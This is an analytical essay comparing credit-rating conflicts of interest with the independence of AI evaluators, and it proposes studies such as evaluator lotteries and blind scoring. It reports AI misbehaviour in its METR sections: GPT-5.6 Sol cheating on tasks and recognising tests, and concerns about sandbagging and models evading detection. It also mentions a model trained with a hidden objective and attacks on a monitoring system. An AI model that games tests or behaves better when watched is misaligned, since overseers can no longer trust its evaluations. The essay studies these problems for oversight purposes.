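The credit rating agencies have said that a grade means the same thing for every kind of debt. *Credit ratings across asset classes* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund, 2017), published in the Review of Finance, tested this on Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. The results below are for debt rated A, two full grades below AAA. Structured products are securities built from pools of other debts, including CDOs.

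| Type of debt | Defaulted | Downgrades minus upgrades | Accuracy ratio, all grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal | 0.00% | −48.1% | 0.44 |
| Sovereign | 0.00% | −17.7% | 0.36 |
| Corporate | 0.51% | 12.4% | 0.40 |
| Financial companies | 4.13% | −2.3% | 0.30 |
| Structured products | 26.97% | 36.4% | 0.16 |

The municipal figure covers only a sample of bonds. Rice University's *All credit ratings not created equal* (2011) reported different default rates from an earlier version of the study: 0.49% for municipal bonds, 1.83% for corporate bonds and 27.2% for structured products. Structured products defaulted about 15 times as often as corporate bonds in the earlier version and 53 times as often in the published one. The size of the gap evidently depends on the data and definitions, but in both versions an A rating meant a much higher default rate for structured products than for corporate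 bonds.

Cornaggia and colleagues blame incentives, because the rating agencies were most generous to the kinds of debt that earned them the most. In 2005 the agencies' revenue from structured products was 2.5 times their revenue from corporate bonds. Municipal and sovereign bonds earned them less than corporate bonds did, and got the harshest ratings.

Structured products were also the newest of the five types of debt. With so few types, ranking them by revenue gives much the same order as ranking them by novelty, so the comparison can't show which of the two explains the results. The published abstract is more cautious than the earlier publicity and attributes the results to differences in underlying risk as well as incentives.

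Cornaggia and colleagues answer a related objection, that issuers of hard-to-assess debt can publish the highest of several honest ratings. Municipal bonds are also hard to assess, because cities' accounting standards vary, but their ratings were if anything too harsh. This is evidence against selection as the main cause, but much weaker evidence against novelty, because agencies had watched cities repay their debts for decades.

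The accuracy ratio is better evidence about novelty. It measures how well the grades rank debts by risk, and would be about zero for grades assigned at random. If an agency had graded every structured product two notches too high, the ranking would still have been right and the ratio could have stayed high. A ratio of 0.16 means that Moody's had trouble telling the safer products from the riskier ones, as one would expect from an immature method. Favours to some issuers but not others would also have distorted the ranking, so the low ratio rules out only uniform generosity as the explanation.

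A high default rate after a crash is also weaker evidence of a bad rating than it appears. Suppose a housing crash had a 2% chance of happening during the life of these products, and that 27% of the A-rated ones would default in a crash and none otherwise. Their expected default rate would have been 2% × 27%, or 0.54%, about the same as for corporate bonds. An agency could have rated them correctly and still have looked badly wrong after a crash. But the crash can't fully explain the differences between types of debt, because they also appeared outside the crisis years, though they were largest during the crisis.

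Honest errors should shrink as analysts gain experience. Yet Griffin and Tang found that the agency's upward adjustments to CDO ratings grew every year after 2004, when its analysts had more experience than ever. This suggests a conflict of interest, but the mortgages were also changing. According to *Structured finance then and now* (2019), from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, the share of American subprime mortgages without full proof of the borrower's income rose from about 28% in 2001 to more than 50% in 2006. Experience with the older mortgages may have helped analysts little, or even made them overconfident.

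### Mortgage debt and company loans

A narrower comparison, between mortgage CDOs and CLOs (CDOs built from company loans), holds the payment model constant. The same agencies rated both, and the issuers paid for the ratings. Both turned risky debts into securities that were mostly AAA. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings*, examined 3,912 CLO tranches and found that 70.7% by value were AAA, although the loans behind most of the deals had an average rating of B, five full grades lower. They suspected that issuers had used a standard template to get the highest ratings at the lowest cost.

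Mortgage CDOs fared much worse than CLOs. Most of Moody's Aaa tranches from mortgage CDOs issued in 2006 eventually failed. *CLO Performance*, by Cordell, Roberts and Schwert, followed more than 2,000 CLOs between 1997 and March 2021. Among tranches issued up to 2013 and rated BBB or higher, 0.23% defaulted. CLO tranches defaulted less often than corporate bonds with the same rating, though the differences were hard to establish statistically. *CLOs deserve a fair trial*, an opinion piece in the trade publication GlobalCapital, cites S&P's count of 40 defaults among American CLO tranches, only one of them rated AA.

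The two products differed mainly in what they held. In 2006 almost 70% of the debt in new CDOs consisted of subprime mortgage securities, and another 15% came from other CDOs. CLOs held loans to many companies in different industries. As BIS points out, agencies also had a long record of defaults on risky company debt, so they could estimate the frequency of joint defaults more confidently for these loans than for subprime mortgages.

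The mortgage securities also magnified any mistake, because they were usually slices of larger pools. Suppose a slice absorbs a mortgage pool's losses between 5% and 8%. The slice loses nothing if the pool loses 5%, but is worthless if the pool loses 8%. A 3-point error in estimating nationwide mortgage losses can therefore wipe out most of what a CDO owns, including the debts that were supposed to protect its AAA tranche. In a CLO, which holds loans directly, the same error costs 3% of the pool.

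The lower tranches of a typical CLO could absorb much more than that. In one deal that Benmelech and Dlugosz describe, $300 million of debts, mostly company loans, supported $236 million of AAA notes, which left a cushion of 21%. The expected default rate was about 14%. If each defaulted loan lost half its value, the deal would lose 7%, or a third of the cushion.

If fees alone had caused the failures, the CLOs should have failed too. The contrast is good evidence that most of the losses on mortgage CDOs came from misjudging mortgages, but it doesn't show that every misjudgment was honest. The agencies rated the mortgage slices before they rated the CDOs that held them, so any leniency towards the slices carried over into the CDOs. It is also unclear whether the two products were equally profitable for the analysts who rated them. An agency eager for mortgage business may have had less reason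 to question its assumptions about house prices.

### Why surviving a crisis doesn't prove a fair rating

A CLO tranche with an inflated rating can still survive if its cushion is larger than the pool's losses, so the survival of the AAA tranches doesn't show that their ratings were unbiased. Suppose an honest analyst would have required a cushion of 35%, the agency accepted 28% to please the issuer who pays its fee, and the pool then lost 20%. The AAA investors would get all their money back, even though the cushion was 7 points too small.

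There is some evidence that this happened. Griffin and Tang found that upward adjustments were about twice as large for CDOs built from company loans as for those built mostly from mortgage debt, so the agency departed further from its model on the product that survived. The model's assumptions could also have been lenient, so the adjustments may not capture all of the leniency, but they make it hard to treat survival as proof of strict grading.

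The CLOs also came closer to trouble than their default rates suggest. Cordell and colleagues found that at the end of 2008, the market value of the loans behind the median AAA tranche was only 91% of what investors were owed. But the CLOs had borrowed for the long term, and falling prices did not force them to sell. They could wait for prices to recover and reinvest in cheap loans in the meantime. The outcome therefore depended on how the CLOs borrowed as well as on the quality of the loans. A rating should take such protections into account, so the fall in prices doesn't show that the AAA grades were wrong.

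Even thousands of surviving tranches provide little evidence that their ratings were sound, since they all went through the same crises. Suppose AAA tranches with sound cushions would fail in one severe crisis out of 100, and those with inflated ratings in one out of ten. The sound tranches would have a 98% chance of surviving two crises, and those with inflated ratings 81%. Surviving both 2008 and the first year of the pandemic therefore multiplies the odds that the ratings were sound by only about 1.2. Cordell and colleagues accept that any mistakes may be "as yet unrealized", and the lack of downgrades in 2020 doesn't rule that out.

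After the 2008 crisis, the credit rating agencies raised their assumed default rates for CLOs and tripled the assumed tendency of the loans to default together. The AAA share of a typical CLO fell from 72% to 61%. Issuers were still paying the agencies, so the fees did not prevent them from becoming stricter once they had seen a disaster. But by then investors and regulators were also watching closely, and being too lenient had become bad for business.

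### Faults in established AI tests

AI evaluators have no record comparable to the decades of defaults that bond analysts can study. Even an established AI test has usually been in wide use for only a few years. Developers and Epoch AI get nearly the same scores on GPQA-Diamond, but two evaluators can agree on a score and both be wrong about what it means. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a mathematics test has poor construct validity if a model can pass it by remembering answers.

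In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found basic weaknesses in many of them. About 78% of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as was often the case for safety concepts such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing results. The reviewers' judgments were not very consistent (agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so small differences between these percentages don't mean much.

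Only some of these faults favour developers. Bean and colleagues mention the American AIME mathematics exam, whose writers chose numbers that students could handle without a calculator, so a model that struggles with large numbers will score better than it should. But 21.1% of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format, and a model that knows the answer can fail by getting the format wrong. Vague definitions give a conflicted evaluator room to be lenient, especially about safety, but they are common enough in academic work that they can be explained without a conflict of interest.

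Grading faults provide clearer evidence of honest error. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) looked for faulty questions by comparing many models' answers. On a sound question, models that do well on the rest of the test should usually do better than weak models. If the pattern is reversed, the question may have a wrong official answer, ambiguous wording or a bad grading rule. Experts checked the 50 most suspicious questions on each of nine benchmarks. On the worst benchmark, 84% of those questions were faulty.

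The researchers also examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. About 30 were faulty in the version they used, and in about 28 of those the fault was in the grading. For one question, the answer was $7 and the automatic grader rejected $7.00. Such mistakes make models look worse than they are, which no developer selling a model would want. One of the researchers, Sanmi Koyejo, acknowledges support from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, which would welcome evidence that their models deserve higher scores. But readers can confirm a grading error like this one themselves, without relying on the researchers' impartiality.

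Shared faults can still hurt some models more than others. An earlier correction of ambiguous questions and wrong official answers in GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second-highest. Someone who saw only the original ranking might have suspected a bias against DeepSeek.

These errors can also last for years, because a benchmark's authors often move on after publishing it. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) reports that many benchmark organizations accept the need for better tests but are reluctant to commit to improving them continuously. A test can therefore be old and popular but not mature in the way corporate bond ratings are.

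Testing a new model can produce errors even when the test is old. The hosting companies that Epoch AI tried served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Hosts usually fix such faults over time, but evaluators want to publish results as soon as a model comes out. The faults lower a new model's scores when its developer most wants good publicity, so the developer's money is unlikely to be the cause.

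### Measuring very long tasks

Evaluators have much less experience of testing whether a model can finish a long piece of work without help. METR measures this with a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. The length is the time a skilled person needs, and the model itself may be much faster. METR times people on software tasks, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a curve that can be written as

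probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model has a one-half probability of success), and s determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. If s is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

The time horizon is hard to estimate for strong models because METR has few tasks long enough that these models fail them. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, it reported at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added that model to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not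 reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR also describes errors that the intervals don't cover. The people it times are skilled but unfamiliar with the particular task, so they probably take longer than a professional doing similar work on the job. Models also do much worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when a program checks it. Both problems make the horizon look longer than it would be in a real workplace. In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake in its calculations. METR takes no money from the developers, so payment from them can't explain these errors.

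### Deciding what to do about cheating

A model cheats on a test when it gets credit by exploiting a fault in the test or breaking the rules, instead of doing the work. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
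|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, with the same model, tasks and evaluator. The way cheating is counted can produce such a gap. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the evaluator leaves out the five cheating attempts, the rate is three out of five, or 60%. The model's 50% horizon is shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

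None of the three rules for scoring cheating is obviously right. A model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure may understate its ability. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out discards some of the most informative tasks, which is why the resulting interval is so wide. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three results a robust measurement. The amount of cheating may also depend on how the evaluator words its instructions.

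A conflicted evaluator could take advantage of this without reporting a false number, by emphasizing 270 hours to customers and 11 hours to a safety regulator. METR instead published all three figures. Its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals relied on the general trend in AI and on test scores OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's report. METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

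### When a model recognizes a test

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and show considerable awareness of its situation. Recognizing a test doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour, but it makes good behaviour harder to interpret.

Suppose a model breaks its instructions 10% of the time in ordinary use but only 2% of the time when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes three-quarters of the tests, an evaluator will observe a rate of 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%, which is 6 percentage points below the rate in ordinary use. This error favours the developer, but an unpaid evaluator using the same tests would make it too.

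If a developer lets paid evaluators work inside the company, they may be able to build tests that look more like the model's ordinary work. They would then report more misbehaviour than unpaid outsiders, and a simple comparison of the two groups' reports would make the outsiders look lenient.

Evaluators can look for signs of this problem in a model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident in its results. The method works only if a model writes down what it is doing, and it depends partly on what the developer tells the evaluator.

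GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If later models misbehave much less in tests, METR may become more worried, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. Bond rating agencies could expect their estimates to improve as they saw more defaults, but AI evaluators can't count on similar improvement, because new models may get better at recognizing tests as fast as the tests improve. An error that persists for years is therefore weaker evidence of a conflict of interest in AI evaluation than in bond ratings.

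### Errors against the developer's interest

An error that hurts the developer is unlikely to result from the developer's funding, so it suggests an honest mistake. But the same error can hurt a developer that wants to sell a model and help one that wants to argue that it is safe.

| Error | Effect on the result | When selling the model | When arguing it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader rejects correct answers | Ability looks too low | Hurts | Helps |
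| The hosting company cuts answers short | Ability looks too low | Hurts | Helps |
| The evaluator misses cheating | Ability looks too high | Helps | Hurts |
| The people METR times don't know the job | Ability looks too high | Helps | Hurts |
| The model behaves better when it recognizes a test | Danger looks too low | Helps if customers care about safety | Helps |

The last error in the table is the only one that never hurts the developer, and it comes from the model's behaviour, not the evaluator's. Weak models can also look safe because they misunderstand a test, even if nobody is biased. Truong and colleagues describe a safety test that used the slang word "bird" to ask for an insulting story about a woman. Models that misunderstood the word and wrote about actual birds got better safety scores.

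Counting errors in each direction would not be enough to measure a conflict of interest. Automatic graders tend to reject correct answers because they look for an exact match, and they would do so whoever paid for the test.

Seeing which errors an evaluator corrects would be more revealing. An honest evaluator should repair a faulty grader as readily in a test of dangerous hacking skills as in a test of ordinary programming. If paid evaluators usually find and fix the faults that lower a client's programming score, but leave the same faults in tests of dangerous skills, it would be hard to blame the immaturity of the method, because they would have shown that they knew how to fix them. Published studies of benchmark faults can't provide this evidence because they don't record who noticed each fault, when, or whether the correction helped a client.

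### Paid and unpaid evaluators of one new capability

Large errors on new capabilities can come from a conflict of interest or from honest error. To tell which, an analyst has to compare paid and unpaid evaluators on the same new capability, where both face the same immature methods. Suppose again that developer X pays evaluator A but not B, and developer Y pays neither. The table gives A's score minus B's on an established programming test and a new test of long tasks.

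| | Developer X | Developer Y | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established test | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| New test | 12 | 5 | 7 |

The new test is immature, which may explain why A and B differ by 5 points even on Y. But that doesn't easily explain why A is another 7 points more generous to X, the developer that pays it, when this extra generosity is only 1 point on the established test.

Chance could easily hide the difference at present. METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol spans a factor of eight. If all four time horizons in a double comparison were this uncertain, with independent errors, A would have to exaggerate X's horizon about eightfold, relative to its treatment of Y, for the result to be statistically significant. The evaluators could reduce that noise by using the same tasks, and they would need to agree on how to count cheating before either saw the results.

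## Studies that could separate the two explanations

In most of the evidence so far, somebody chose which evaluator to pay, and the reasons for that choice could also have affected the result. An experimenter can remove this problem by assigning evaluators at random, as economists did with auditors who measure factory pollution in India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires many of its dirtiest factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution three times a year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors and factories told economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Taking the readings properly cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably skipped some of them.

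Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on 473 factories. They randomly moved about half to a new system for two years, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- a lottery chose the factory's auditor;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with an average of 24,000 under the old system;
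- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, typically within about ten days;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. The colleges that did the rechecks used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors. Honest measurement error would not make readings cluster just under a legal limit, so the auditors were evidently inventing numbers.

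Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the fund paid, which a lack of skill can't explain. When Duflo and colleagues also subtracted the rechecked pollution level, the difference within firms was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

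The lottery shows that the four changes together caused the improvement, but not how much each contributed. The best clue is that reported pollution jumped under the new system, but not the old one, when the bonus for accuracy began. This is a comparison over time, though, and not part of the randomization. Some of the improvement may also have come from paying auditors enough to do the work, rather than from removing a conflict of interest. But the extra pay was slightly less than the estimated extra cost of doing the work properly, so the higher fee alone gave auditors little reason to be honest.

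Vannutelli tested part of the same idea in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, which studied a reform that assigned local governments' auditors at random instead of letting local politicians control who audited them. The reform broke the auditors' connections with mayors. Because it was introduced in stages, places with it could be compared to places without it.

In Gujarat, anyone who doubted a reading could measure the same chimney again. An AI evaluator can likewise rerun a programming test, but nobody can remeasure the chance that a model will help someone build a biological weapon. To study risks like that, researchers have to compare evaluators with one another or create cases where the right answer is known.

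### Choosing AI evaluators by lottery

The closest AI equivalent would be a fund that collects fees from every developer and assigns them qualified evaluators at random. Some evaluations would have to stay under the existing arrangement for comparison. The study could also improve on the one in Gujarat by varying who chooses the evaluator separately from who pays. The average safety scores below are invented.

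| | Developer pays | Fund pays |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the evaluator | 76 | 75 |
| Lottery chooses the evaluator | 73 | 72 |

Because evaluations are assigned to the four boxes at random, the systems in each box should be about equally safe. Here the developer's choice of evaluator adds 3 points and its payment adds 1, so banning fees would remove much less leniency than assigning evaluators by lottery. The experiment isolates the effects of choice and payment, but it cannot detect errors that all evaluators share. If the true score were 60, for example, the scores in all four boxes would be at least 12 points too high, and comparing them would not reveal this.

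The number of evaluations is a practical limit. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 2-point effect takes roughly 200 scores. Five developers each releasing a model every two months would provide 30 models a year, or 210 scores with seven tests per model, but scores for the same model are not independent. Events outside an evaluator's own experimental condition might also improve or worsen its behavior. An evaluator assigned to a developer by lottery may hope that the developer will hire it later. In Gujarat, tentative evidence suggested that auditors also became more accurate under the old system after a recent recheck, which would make the new system's effect look smaller.

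Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund much like this one. A law would make companies pay, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Companies could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or missing qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block, which would serve the same purpose as the rechecks in Gujarat. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result, or for finding more failures, because paying them by the failure would bias them in the other direction.

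Their administrator would mostly choose evaluators on merit, though, with rotation as one option when several qualify. Choosing on merit is sensible for getting a good evaluation, but it would spoil the experiment because the best evaluators would tend to get the hardest systems. A lottery among the evaluators that meet the standard would keep the comparison fair with little loss of quality.

### Scoring the same transcripts blind

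Two evaluators often disagree because they ran a model in different harnesses. A study can remove that difference by giving both evaluators the same transcripts (records of what the model did). It can also hide the developer's name on a random half of them.

For example, a team paid by the developer might judge 6% of transcripts harmful when the client is named and 9% when it isn't, while an unpaid team judges 10% harmful in both cases. Knowing the client's identity would then have made the paid team 3 points more lenient. The remaining 1-point gap when the client isn't named would reflect the teams' ordinary habits. If 15% of the transcripts were really harmful, both teams would also have missed many of them through honest error.

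This design tests only the last stage of an evaluation. With the credit ratings, it might have caught the committee's generous adjustments, but not lenient assumptions in the rating model. Scorers may also recognize an AI model from its style, so the researchers should ask them to guess the developer and check whether they do better than chance.

No known study has done this with paid and unpaid AI evaluators. The pilot report by Bowman and colleagues came close in one respect, because an internal Anthropic team and METR both reviewed it and Anthropic published both reviews. But both teams knew whose report they were reading.

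A blind test is more informative when the researchers running it know the right answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to look for anything worrying without telling them about the goal or the training. Three teams found the goal. If paid teams missed planted faults like this more often than equally skilled unpaid teams, the fee would be a likely reason. Faults that every team missed would show weaknesses in the methods.

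Four paid and four unpaid teams would be far too few. If three unpaid teams and one paid team succeeded, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur about 24% of the time even if payment made no difference. Teams may also try harder when they know they are being tested. Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping simulated cases into an evaluator's ordinary work, a practice borrowed from forensic laboratories. For this study, the developer would have to help plant a fault in what looked like its own model, which it may not want to do.

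### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

A developer's rival has a reason to judge the developer's models harshly, so the rival's praise is more informative than its criticism. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, with some outer safeguards relaxed, and published the results together in August.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly outperformed its own o3 at following a system's instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them. The Claude models were generally worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. In tests for made-up facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found o3 the most robust model, but that GPT-4o,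 GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more readily helped with misuse, including by giving instructions for making drugs.

Neither company seems to have tried to embarrass the other. OpenAI reported that its automatic grader had made mistakes in one jailbreak test, and that Claude did about as well as o3 with those mistakes taken into account. An evaluator that wanted its rival to look bad could have left them unreported. But each company knew that the other was about to publish results on its models, which may have made both gentler.

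When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, the results could not separate a conflict of interest from honest error, because the companies used different tests. OpenAI warned against treating the results as exact comparisons. In one test, people had developed the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude. That probably made Claude look better than it was, since nobody had looked for its particular weaknesses. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reported that Anthropic called the science of alignment evaluations "new and far from mature".

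A better version would have both companies run the same tests on both companies' models. If OpenAI scored its own models 6 points above Anthropic's, and Anthropic scored OpenAI's models 2 points below its own, their combined favouritism would be 8 points. A third evaluator would be needed to show how much came from each company. Even then, the study would measure employees' loyalty and competitors' hostility, not the effect of fees on outside firms. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the companies had come close to agreeing on more testing of each other's models.

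### Registering plans and tests in advance

An evaluator can publish its plan before it sees any results, including the harness, the number of runs, the treatment of cheating and the threshold for danger. Outsiders can then count its departures from the plan and see whom they helped, as Griffin and Tang did with CDO ratings. Publishing the plan also leaves the evaluator fewer decisions to make later. If the gap between paid and unpaid evaluators narrows when both publish their plans first, the fees had probably been influencing those decisions. An error that stays the same in both groups is more likely to come from the method.

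A paid evaluator could still register a lenient plan. A plan can also leave out the decision that turns out to matter most. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 estimate of its research speed-up fell just short of its threshold, but the company would already have crossed it under a standard that counted the threshold as crossed once the company could no longer rule that out.

Kalkar and colleagues would require evaluators to submit a plan when they bid for the work, before they have a client to please. The plan would name the question, the exact version of the system, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. Evaluators could change it, but they would have to record and justify any change, and their reports would separate planned tests from later exploration.

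A register of every test a developer commissioned, including those it abandoned or kept private, would give readers the full list they need to detect selective reporting. The main weakness is that a developer could try a test informally and register it only if the first results looked good.

A central fund would make evasion harder, because it would have a record of every evaluation it paid for. Kalkar and colleagues also want every evaluation to produce a public statement of its scope, result and limits. "Insufficient evidence" would be an acceptable result, so a company could not avoid a bad finding by withholding information. A California law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors, but the register doesn't show which of their results are missing.

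Shared standards would also make it easier to spot evaluators who depart from them. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to start their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. But if its standards were too lenient, every evaluator that followed them would make the same error, and comparing paid and unpaid evaluators would not reveal it.

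### Checking predictions against events

Economists could check credit ratings against whether borrowers later defaulted or repaid. AI evaluators could make their forecasts checkable too, by stating the probability of a particular event by a particular date. If paid evaluators consistently predicted less trouble than unpaid ones and were wrong more often, that would point to a conflict of interest. If both groups were wrong in the same way, their shared methods would be the more likely cause.

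Catastrophes are too rare to use for checking evaluators' risk estimates. Suppose one evaluator estimates that each model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster within a year, and another estimates 5%. If 20 models go a year without a disaster, the odds that the first evaluator is right rather than the second rise by a factor of only 2.3.

Researchers would learn more from predictions about smaller events. Charnock and colleagues describe a trial in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Paid and unpaid evaluators could have predicted beforehand how many weaknesses the employee would find, and everyone would have known the result within a month.

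Records of events outside the companies are poor. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports concerns that developers highlight successes more than failures, and that records of software vulnerabilities usually don't mention AI's part in them. Estimates of damage vary widely between sources. As AI becomes part of ordinary attacks, it will also be harder to know how much harm would have occurred without it. Missing incidents are a particular problem for this design because they make the lenient evaluator look more accurate.

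AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance, which would put insurers' own money at stake when they estimate risk. If their estimates were close to those of evaluators that developers pay, it would be harder to blame developers' fees for any error the evaluators made. But AIG also had its own money at stake before 2008 and still underestimated the risk of mortgage CDOs.

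### What the 2026 laws and proposals require

As AI companies expanded their work with outside evaluators in autumn 2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence. Several new laws and bills rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government licenses or approves to check AI systems.

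| Measure | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed | Large developers must have a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Passed | The state recognizes qualified verification organizations, but developers need not use them |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed | A voluntary pilot with up to five verification organizations |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress | The largest developers would need an assessment every six months |
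| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Applies to companies that sign | Qualified independent evaluators must test models |

The status of the American measures comes from a review by Kalkar and colleagues, which lists SB 813 as passed in September 2026. AI Frontiers had earlier counted the bill as failed.

These measures would produce more outside evaluations, but none is known to require a lottery or a pooled fund. AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. The Illinois law requires auditors to be financially independent of the developer, but it also requires the developer to hire the auditor, who could lose the contract the following year. Differences between states will not provide a natural experiment like the staged reform Vannutelli studied, because the same few companies operate in every state. Connecticut could create a small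 experiment by drawing lots among its five organizations.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" and want companies, donors and insurers to pay for studies of how good the audits are. Such a body could run the rechecks and blind tests.

The shortage of evaluators is probably the hardest obstacle. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified people that overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. A lottery would keep developers from choosing their evaluators, but paid and unpaid evaluators drawn from a pool of former colleagues might still share the same assumptions.

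Confidentiality is a stronger objection to a lottery than to the current arrangement, because a developer would have to open its systems to an evaluator it didn't choose. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, and making them wait before joining a competitor. These measures would help, but Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how much protection is enough. It has to be strong enough that developers aren't discouraged from granting access, but not so strong that they can hide bad findings.

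The studies would also require money and staff time. Rechecking a fifth of all evaluations, as in Gujarat, would increase the total cost by about 20% if each recheck cost as much as the original evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues would charge developers for this, with fees based on the amount and complexity of the work.

Finally, leading developers release a new model about every two months, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. That is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether a model is safe to use, but less so for a study of evaluators, which could use a model the developer has already retired. The developer would have fewer secrets to protect, but it would also care less about the result, so the study might underestimate the pressure on a paid evaluator just before a launch.
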